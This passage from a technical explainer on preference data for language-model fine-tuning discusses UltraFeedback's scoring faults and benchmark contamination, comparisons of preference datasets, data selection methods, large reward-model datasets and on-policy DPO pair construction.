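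Averaging the scores also settles conflicts between the four aspects. Llama's response beats GPT-3.5 Turbo's on honesty, but the final pair does not show this. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 abstract, examines a conflict with safety, which GPT-4 never scored. The study rescored 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%. That is slightly but significantly below chance, so the labels are closer to being unrelated to safety than opposed to it. Cui and colleagues had deliberately added no safety conversations.

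### How well GPT-4's scores predict human preferences

To test the scores, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model called UltraRM, starting from Llama 2 13B. Its loss uses the size of the lead that DPO ignores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two responses' scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher. The loss is 0.34 if GPT-4's scores differ only slightly ($m = 0.1$), but 0.69 if they differ by a lot ($m = 1$). Training therefore pushes the reward model's scores further apart for pairs with a larger difference in GPT-4's scores.

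The researchers used four datasets with human labels to measure how often UltraRM picked the response that people preferred. Two of these are WebGPT, which contains answers written with the help of web searches, and Stanford SHP, which contains online posts ranked by readers' votes.

| Training data for UltraRM | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
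| UltraFeedback only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback plus human-labelled sets | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| The same, but with GPT-4's overall scores | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a reward model trained only on GPT-4's judgments of responses to other prompts picked the response that crowdworkers preferred two times out of three. Noise in HH's labels may limit even a perfect reward model to about 75% accuracy.

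Adding human-labelled data raised UltraRM's accuracy to 71.0%, but mainly by helping it predict more labels of the same kind. The 409,677 added pairs came from Anthropic Helpful, the OpenAI summaries and Stanford SHP, which are also three of the four test sets. On the fourth, WebGPT, which the researchers kept out of training, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points.

Cui and colleagues also used UltraRM to tune UltraLM-13B with PPO, which raised the model's average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 had both supplied the training labels and judged these tests, so the researchers asked three students to judge some of the same comparisons. On 266 of them, the students' majority verdict gave the tuned model a 64.3% win rate, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. The students and GPT-4 disagreed more on some prompt sets. On prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 preferred the model in 61.0% of comparisons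 and the students in 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct the students preferred it more often than GPT-4 did.

### Faulty scores and leaked test questions

Staff at Argilla, a data company, found a fault in the scores by sorting the pairs and reading those at the top. In notes on a model called Notus, dvilasuero describes chosen responses that had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. Argilla narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the UltraFeedback team. The fault affected training because, by Argilla's account, responses in the released Zephyr data were ranked by overall score, although the Zephyr paper describes using a mean.

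Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect scores, and the chosen response changed in about half of them. The fault can't explain most of these changes, since it affected only 2,000 examples, at most 3% of the prompts. The response with GPT-4's highest overall score must often differ from the one with the highest average aspect score. For many prompts, the best two or three responses are probably so close in quality that small changes in the scoring method change which one ranks first.

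Notus used Zephyr's training recipe with the new pairs and beat Zephyr-7B-Beta on AlpacaEval. Argilla left open whether the aspect scores would still do better than the overall scores once those were corrected.

The second fault is that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, which is also a benchmark. Cui and colleagues had searched for 13-token sequences shared with three chat tests and removed 48 prompts. They did not search other benchmarks thoroughly, and advised users to do so. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a thread on a public leaderboard's discussion page, natolambert pointed out that Zephyr-7B-Beta had been trained on TruthfulQA's questions, which probably inflated its score. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread for inactivity. Argilla released a cleaned version of the dataset without the TruthfulQA prompts.

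### One starting model, fourteen datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared that cleaned version with other preference datasets, which the classroom exercises don't do. They ran DPO on one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, separately with each of 14 datasets, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills. The table shows some of the datasets. HelpSteer's labels come from people, who rated several aspects of each response. Nectar is another synthetic collection.

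| Preference data | None (SFT model) | HH | HelpSteer | Chatbot Arena 2024 | Nectar | UltraFeedback, overall score | UltraFeedback, mean of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | – | 158,530 | 9,270 | 34,269 | 180,099 | 60,908 | 60,908 |
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
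| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 65.6 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.5 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

HH made the model more truthful and slightly safer, but a little worse at reasoning and coding. UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by nearly 13 points and instruction-following by nearly 9, with no loss in reasoning or coding. None of the 14 datasets changed factual knowledge by more than a point, so preference tuning on such data mainly changes how a model answers.

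Size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead, since HH is the larger set. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH to 60,908 pairs to match UltraFeedback, the model trained on it averaged 57.8. When they used PPO with the equal-sized sets, the model trained on UltraFeedback again scored higher, 62.2 to 57.9.

HH and UltraFeedback differ in their prompts, response models, judges and scoring method, so we can't tell from this result which of these matters. Other datasets in the full comparison help a little. AlpacaFarm comes in one version labeled by people, which averaged 56.2, and another labeled by GPT-4, which averaged 56.9 with twice as many pairs. Replacing people with GPT-4 therefore seems to make little difference by itself. The two versions of UltraFeedback give the cleanest comparison, because only their scores differ. The version with aspect scores did 0.7 points better, which gives a tentative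 answer to Argilla's question.

Part of UltraFeedback's advantage may also come from how the models were tested. The instruction-following score combines AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, with IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as a minimum word count. Ivison and colleagues noticed that as their PPO models fitted GPT-4's preferences more closely, the models scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse at mathematics. The choice of test is less likely to explain the gain in truthfulness, because the benchmark's questions were not in the training data and the score came from classifiers rather than GPT-4's preferences.

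### Response strength and prompt sources within UltraFeedback

Ivison and colleagues then tuned the same model on parts of UltraFeedback. They sorted the 17 response models into three groups by the average score GPT-4 gave them, which ranged from 4.50 for GPT-4 itself to 2.57 for Falcon-40B. For each group they built 10,000 pairs, with both responses from models in that group. They also built a separate set from each prompt source.

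| Part of UltraFeedback | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average of all six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models' responses | 10,000 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle models' responses | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak models' responses | 10,000 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| FLAN prompts | 20,939 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 19,948 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| Evol-Instruct prompts | 10,000 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
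| UltraChat prompts | 9,929 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| Full cleaned set | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The strength of the models that wrote the responses made little difference. Responses from the weak group, which included Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, trained the model about as well as those from the group that included GPT-4. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's rankings matter more than the quality of the responses.

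That conclusion probably goes a little too far. Training on any of the three groups raised the average by only 0.5 to 1.3 points over the SFT model, compared with 4.2 for the full set. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for the smaller gains: the groups had fewer pairs, and they lacked the wide gaps between a strong model's response and a weak model's. It shows that strong responses alone don't reproduce the full benefit, but not that the strength of the responses is irrelevant in mixed pairs.

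The prompt sources had more distinct effects. FLAN helped truthfulness most, and ShareGPT helped instruction-following most but lowered safety from 91.8 to 87.5. UltraChat did best on reasoning. Every source except TruthfulQA led on at least one skill, but none came close to the full set's average score, which supports mixing them.

The TruthfulQA row is also relevant to the contamination problem. A model trained only on the benchmark's own questions scored slightly lower on that benchmark than it had before training. This suggests that exposure to the prompts isn't enough to produce a large gain, but the run was very short, with 811 pairs, so it doesn't rule out that contamination raised Zephyr's score.

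### How UltraFeedback compares with later datasets

These experiments date from 2024 and mostly use a single model based on Llama 2. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five newer or still popular datasets on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It averages scores over 14 benchmarks, which include more mathematics and coding than a chat test would.

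Training on UltraFeedback improved all eight models over their SFT versions, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. The preference data for Tülu 3, a later model in the Tülu series, gave better results than UltraFeedback on all eight, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. That dataset has about 270,000 pairs, many of them also in UltraFeedback, so it is partly an extension of the older collection. UltraFeedback did better than another mixture, ORPO-mix, on five models and worse on three. The comparison did not include HH.

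The gain in instruction-following was less reliable than the earlier results suggested. On IFEval, which scores responses without a judge model, UltraFeedback raised a Qwen model's score from 68.1 to 75.7 but lowered a Llama model's from 72.5 to 71.6. The Tülu 3 data raised both models' scores to about 80. GPT-4's approval evidently doesn't always mean that a response meets an exact requirement.

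Djuhera and colleagues also checked the rankings with an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback and three of the other datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the reward model's own mistakes, but the result is still a reason not to assume that UltraFeedback's labels are clean. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a method for handling wrong labels and uses the binarized set as its main training data. It simulates noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 5 to 30% of pairs, and compares the results with a version that has no added swaps but still contains whatever mistakes GPT-4 made.

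### Why training on UltraFeedback is partly distillation

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Liu and colleagues describe DPO on UltraFeedback as distillation, because other models wrote the responses and GPT-4 graded them. The Zephyr paper calls its procedure "distilled DPO".

The responses carry some of this influence. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM-70B and Bard had the four highest average scores in the pool. With four models drawn at random from 17, the chance that at least one of these responds to a given prompt is

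$$1 - \frac{\binom{13}{4}}{\binom{17}{4}} = 1 - \frac{715}{2380} \approx 70\%$$

The chosen response is more likely than the others to come from a larger model, so a small model tuned this way learns in part to write like one. An example in *Zephyr* may show this. When asked to roast the user, the SFT model offered insults about bad taste in music and burnt chicken. After DPO, it offered "constructive criticism" of the user's creativity and communication skills. The second answer sounds like a polite commercial assistant and is arguably a worse response to the request.

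GPT-4's rankings are the other route, and they affect every pair, even one where Alpaca's response ranks above Pythia's. The weak-model experiment suggests that this route works without strong responses to imitate. "Distillation" therefore describes UltraFeedback less exactly than it describes SFT on GPT-4's answers, where the student copies the teacher's text. In DPO the student also learns from responses that the teacher rejected, and some of those are better than anything the student could have written.

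## Does more preference data make a better model?

Dataset size alone predicted little about model quality in the comparisons so far. Training on all of UltraFeedback produced a better model than training on any part of it, but training on HH, which has more than twice as many pairs, produced a worse one. Part of the difficulty is that "more data" can mean more prompts, more pairs for each prompt, more kinds of prompt, or more models writing the responses, and a dataset can grow in one of these ways without growing in the others.

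### New prompts and repeated prompts

The Allen Institute for AI compared new prompts with repeated ones while developing Tülu 3, which it released in November 2024. In one experiment, it ran DPO on progressively larger sets of unique prompts, and scores on several benchmarks rose noticeably with size. It then used about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

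Another Tülu 3 experiment kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and made more pairs from the four responses that each prompt already had, giving sets of 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. On average, the model trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well as the one trained on 64,000, though it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval, school mathematics and reading comprehension. If each run made one pass over its data, as in the training of the final Tülu 3 models, the model trained on the largest set also took six times as many training steps. Since those extra steps didn't raise its average score much, if at all, longer training probably doesn't explain why new prompts helped.

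Repeated prompts add so little partly because their labels overlap. As with the film reviews, the six pairs from four responses carry no more information than a single ranking of the four.

The other reason is that preferences vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose training has to estimate how much better a list is than a paragraph, averaged over everything users might ask. A list may be much better for a recipe and worse for a condolence letter. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of this preference between prompts, and $\omega^2$ the variance between pairs for the same prompt. With $n$ prompts and $k$ independent pairs for each, the usual formula for clustered samples gives the variance of the estimate:

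$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{nk}$$

More pairs per prompt shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, going from one pair per prompt to six cuts the total by 42%, while collecting six times as many prompts cuts it by 83%. The reduction would be smaller than 42% for UltraFeedback, because its six pairs per prompt reuse the same four responses and so aren't independent. Training a language model is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same limit should apply, because pairs about recipes don't show a model how to write a condolence letter, however many there are.

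A small student project at Stanford suggests the same. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The chosen response was always Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected one came from the model. Sets of 65 and 97 pairs, with one pair per sonnet, gave tiny gains over SFT. A set of 325 pairs, made by matching each of 65 originals with up to five model continuations, gave none. These sets are too small to settle the question. The students' larger experiment, on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, used ordinary supervised training with the time fixed at about 14 minutes. Two passes over 283,000 examples gave 86.8% accuracy, against 83.3% for ten passes over 28,300.

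*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) seems to contradict this. It found that, for the same amount of annotation, ranking more responses to fewer prompts generally improved models more than adding prompts did. But the Tülu 3 experiment used only the four responses per prompt that UltraFeedback already had, whereas longer rankings add new ones. With more responses, at least one is more likely to be very good, and this helped even models that only imitated the best response. The gains were largest for a method that learns from whole rankings, which DPO doesn't do. The study also measured success by a reward model's average score, so it doesn't show that the models improved at mathematics or at following exact instructions.

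New prompts don't always help either. Tülu 3's developers compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen during SFT with unseen ones from the same sources, and the unseen prompts did slightly better. Yet they left about 83,000 unseen WildChat prompts out of the final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's average score was higher with only the seen WildChat prompts than with both kinds.

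### Filtering the pairs that already exist

If many pairs add little, removing some of them might cost nothing. Djuhera and colleagues, whose comparison of five public datasets put the Tülu 3 data first, tried to beat it with a smaller mixture called UltraMix. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate each prompt's quality and difficulty and name its type of task, and a separate reward model scored both responses. They then built the mixture in four steps:

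1. They kept a pair only if its prompt was good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and if the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. In each dataset, they dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. In a code-only dataset they kept just the top fifth, so that code wouldn't dominate.
3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs.
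4. They put back 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and code. Then they added 3,000 pairs about information-seeking and reasoning, with high-scoring chosen responses but prompts of only average quality.

The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks for the two models that the researchers studied most closely.

| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
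| None (SFT model) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix after step 3 | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With the 17,000 extra pairs | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models in the study, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. On Llama, 1.9 points of the 2.1-point gain appeared only after pairs were added back to a 170,000-pair version. That version barely beat Tülu 3 on Llama and did worse on two of the smaller models, so the final mixture's gain is weak evidence that the removed pairs were harmful. The last 3,000 pairs added 0.7 points, so the tasks a dataset covers can matter far more than a few per cent difference in its size.

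About 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 data, so it is mostly a cleaned version of that set. The researchers decided what to put back after seeing where the 170,000-pair version was weak, then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks, so the gain on other tasks may be smaller.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, cut much more, keeping about a tenth of UltraFeedback. Their method, BeeS, selects pairs whose chosen response is clearly better by two measures. The first is the difference between the two responses' scores from an existing reward model. The second is the difference $g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)$ from the DPO loss, computed with a small model briefly trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. This difference shows how far that training moved the small model towards the chosen response.

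BeeS turns each measure into a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combines them:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both measures are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, so a pair needs support from both to rank near the top.

The researchers used the 6,000 highest-ranking pairs to tune two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with only basic SFT and the other Meta's finished Instruct model. They also tried a variant of UltraFeedback in which the Instruct model wrote all the responses. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

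| Preference data | Before DPO | 6,000 random pairs | 6,000 BeeS pairs | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, SFT model | 9.6% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct model | 22.9% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Rewritten responses, SFT model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Rewritten responses, Instruct model | 22.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |

The selected pairs beat the full set every time, and the full set beat 6,000 random pairs every time, usually by 5 points or more. Adding more unselected data therefore helped, but careful selection helped more.

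How much selection helps depends on the dataset. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on 2,000 pairs chosen by BeeS gave a win rate of 83% on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 37% for the full set. On HH, BeeS reached 90% and the full set 92%, which is no real difference with 400 test prompts. Choosing HH pairs by the outside reward model alone gave 82%, slightly below random choice, apparently because its scores weren't reliable on HH's conversations.

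The amount of data needed also depends on β. Deng and colleagues found that 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as a full set 20 times larger when β was 0.01 instead of 0.1. A smaller β lets the model change more, so some apparent shortages of data may come from a β high enough to stop training early.

BeeS favours pairs with a wide quality gap, which conflicts with results from the UltraMix study. In that study, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps in another dataset, HelpSteer3, and average scores fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points respectively when they instead kept every pair that the reward model ranked in the same order as the label. The gap filter may have lowered scores partly because it discarded more than half the data. The tests also differ. Wide gaps may teach a model to write responses that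 AlpacaEval's judge scores highly without much improving the knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code that the UltraMix benchmarks mostly cover.

### Choosing which responses to judge

Filtering saves training time but not the cost of the discarded labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead selects pairs before labelling them. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each write a response. A small predictor estimates every response's score and how uncertain that estimate is. The system picks two responses, a judge model decides which is better, and the system updates the predictor with the result before the next batch.

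The researchers propose two rules for picking the pair. DRTS, short for Double Reversed Thompson Sampling, draws a random plausible score for each response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair that could have the widest gap if the estimates are wrong in a favourable direction. With predicted scores $r$, uncertainties $s$ and a setting $c$, it looks for the responses $i$ and $j$ with the largest

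$$(r_i - r_j) + c\,(s_i + s_j)$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have predicted scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 1.5, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and $c$ is 1. The value for A and B is 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, and the value for A and C is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, so DeltaUCB picks A and C. B has the lower predicted score, but C's score is so uncertain that C could be much worse than predicted.

The next table compares these rules with others on UltraFeedback's prompts. The gains are in points over the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The chat-model column averages four benchmarks after DPO, and the last column gives a separately trained reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark.

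| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| Two at random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule, with the new responses | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
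| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's rule. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on a complete set without active selection.

Double Thompson Sampling comes from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. It succeeded at that, but it often paired two strong responses, which made it worse for training than random choice. A good chosen response evidently isn't enough if the rejected one is almost as good.

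The Qwen row is the best evidence here on how the number of models writing responses affects the results. Always using the same two models, with the larger one's response as the chosen one, gave the best chat model and by far the worst reward model. This setup also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO. They blame the lack of variety, which seems plausible because a reward model has to rank whatever it is given, while a chat model only has to move towards better writing.

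Chat models improved mostly on two of the four benchmarks. DRTS added 25.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 14.3 on TruthfulQA, but only about 5 each on school mathematics and IFEval. This fits the suspicion that wide gaps mainly improve how a judge rates responses.

The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of computing. For 10,000 prompts, 30 models have to write 300,000 responses, more than the 256,000 in all of UltraFeedback. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their experiments they generated and scored every response in advance so that they could compare the rules. The method makes most sense when labels come from people, especially scarce experts.

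### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

Researchers have trained reward models on far larger datasets than these studies used for DPO. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They labelled the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one pass through the data and tracked the reward-model loss on other datasets during training.

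| What the test asks | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a planted error or an answer that misses the point | Improves with data | Improves | Improves |
| Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code or knowledge questions | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improves throughout |
| Predict which response people or GPT-4 prefer | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

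On the tests that improved, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same fraction. In the middle row, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing on correctness from data that helped the 72-billion-parameter model, which supports the warning by Bai and colleagues about relying on small models alone.

Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the bottom row. Their model first learned the easy pattern of favoring longer answers. Early in training, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Its accuracy on the second kind of pair slowly rose with training, and it relied less on length and formatting. Some preference tests reward those features, so a model that relies on them less can score lower. Correcting for style put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most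 of these tests, but more data still didn't bring steady gains.

The StackExchange data also gives mixed evidence on whether varied prompts help. In a comparison using 800,000 pairs from each forum, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3. Restricting the subject matter lowered the score only slightly, and the quality of the source mattered more.

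A model trained on the forum data can then be trained on ordinary preference pairs. The forum training helped most when there were few of these pairs. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging code from 60.8% to 69.3% when 7,000 pairs were used, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% when 800,000 were used.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and a reward model trained on the labelled pairs helped sort the rest. The system kept pairs whose labels were consistent with the reward model's scores and sent many of the others back to language models to judge.

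The team ran a test on an early version of its dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

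At least some of the discarded pairs were informative but had the wrong label. The team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs it had discarded and added them to the 26 million, which raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. One of the largest gains was on comparisons where the worse answer has the more impressive style, where accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5%.

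Unlike WorldPM, the Skywork models got much better at predicting people's preferences. On a test made from users' votes between chatbots, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3%, while the earlier open models in the comparison scored 59% to 64%. WorldPM's plateau is therefore probably due to its use of forum votes rather than a general limit on learning preferences, since votes on technical answers are very different from a user's choice between two chatbots.

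### From 10,000 pairs to 300,000

Suppose a class trains on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs and sees gains of 2, 3 and 4 points over the SFT model. If every doubling adds a point, the gain at 300,000 pairs would be 8.9 points. But the formula $6n/(n + 5{,}000)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, also fits all three results exactly. It levels off near 6 points and predicts a gain of 5.9 at 300,000 pairs. The class can't tell from its own results which curve is right, and with noisy benchmark scores, many other curves would also be plausible.

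Using a slope from someone else's experiment is no more reliable. When Deng and colleagues tested random subsets, ten times as much data added 5 points for the SFT model trained on UltraFeedback but only 0.8 for the Instruct model trained on its own responses. The ranking of two methods can also change with dataset size. When Melikidze and colleagues used IPO or SimPO, random pairing did well only with large datasets, so a class that compared it with DRTS at 10,000 pairs would have underestimated it.

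A small random sample also contains few examples of anything rare. The 3,000 pairs that Djuhera and colleagues added last make up 1.6% of UltraMix, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 160 of them. If a skill doesn't improve in the small run, the sample may have had too few examples of it.

Small training runs can reveal bad data. Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs that an outside reward model most strongly ranked in the opposite order to the dataset's labels. The win rate was 26%, compared with 83% for 2,000 random pairs. If 10,000 pairs make a model clearly worse, the class should read some of them and check the training settings before paying for another 290,000.

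## When does it help to train on the model's own responses?

Almost anyone who trains on HH or UltraFeedback today is using responses that other models wrote. A developer can instead have the model in training write both responses in each pair. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of data in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* and got opposite results for different models. A Llama 3 model improved three times as much on its own responses as on UltraFeedback's, while a Zephyr model improved less than half as much on its own responses as on UltraFeedback's. A model's own responses seem to help most when it already answers well some of the time and a judge can pick out those answers.

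### How to make the pairs

The procedure needs a set of prompts, the model and a judge:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model. Two is the minimum, and eight or more is common.
2. Score every response with a judge model or a rule.
3. For each prompt, mark a high-scoring response as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected.
4. Drop pairs with tied scores.
5. Run DPO on the remaining pairs.
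6. Stop there, or go back to step 1 with the newly trained model.

The samples have to differ, so developers add some randomness when the model picks each token. A setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all its responses to a prompt would be the same.

Suppose the prompt is "My train leaves at 14:35 and the walk to the station takes 25 minutes. When should I leave to have 10 minutes to spare?" The model writes four responses, and a judge scores them out of 10. (The example is invented.)

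| Response | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Leave at 14:00. You'll arrive at 14:25, with 10 minutes to spare." | 9 |
| B | "14:00." | 7 |
| C | "Leave at 14:10, so that you arrive at 14:35." | 3 |
| D | "Leave at 14:00", then four paragraphs about planning a journey | 7 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives A over C. B and D can't form a pair because they tie. A program that checked only the time would accept A, B and D. If the preferred response were then picked at random from these three, it might be D, and training would reward its four needless paragraphs. If all four responses had given 14:00, the program would produce no pair, but the judge could still prefer A to D.

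A developer who repeats the procedure also has to decide which reference model to use in later rounds. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, keep the original starting model throughout. Switching to the latest model each time makes the changes add up. If every round reached its ideal result, the model after $K$ rounds would be

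$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore have the same target model as one round at β = 0.033, and after enough rounds the target would produce only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Kim and colleagues saw a hint of this with REBEL, a related method that does switch reference models. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, while a version they had corrected for the problem was still rising, at 44.1%.

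### How often to sample new responses

The next table compares three schedules for 60,000 prompts, with four responses and one pair per prompt. Each schedule makes three passes over the prompts and uses 128 pairs per update.

| Schedule | Responses to write and judge | Age of the responses when used | Practical demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch made beforehand | 240,000 | Up to about 1,400 updates | Sampling and judging finish before training starts, and the pairs can serve for other runs |
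| Three rounds | 720,000 | Up to about 470 updates | Training stops twice for new samples |
| Fully online | 720,000 | None | Sampling, judging and training have to run together |

Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to sample new responses during training. They trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. One version sampled new responses in each of five rounds, and the other made five passes over the batch from the first round. The first version kept improving, while the second levelled off and even got worse after its first pass. Kim and colleagues call the fixed batch off-policy, but the starting model wrote it, so the experiment compares fresh responses with stale ones and doesn't test a model's own responses against another model's.

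They also tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat on UltraFeedback's prompts. Over three rounds of training on new samples, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. But the model trained on fixed data scored higher on TruthfulQA (57.2 vs. 55.5) and on a test of school science (65.6 vs. 64.5). New samples helped the model write responses that the judge rated better, but there was no sign of a wider benefit.

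Sampling after every update may not be necessary. Lanchantin and colleagues found that occasionally refreshing the model copy that generates responses worked about as well as fully online training, and that both worked much better than never refreshing it.

Sampling takes the most compute when each response is long. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Each response is a research session of searches and page visits, with reasoning in between. They first fine-tuned the model on 33,000 sessions by stronger models, then had it attempt each new task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the team paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, dropping ties. In the train example, this rule would give three pairs: A over C, A over D, and B over C. The team used about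 21,000 such pairs for one offline round of DPO.

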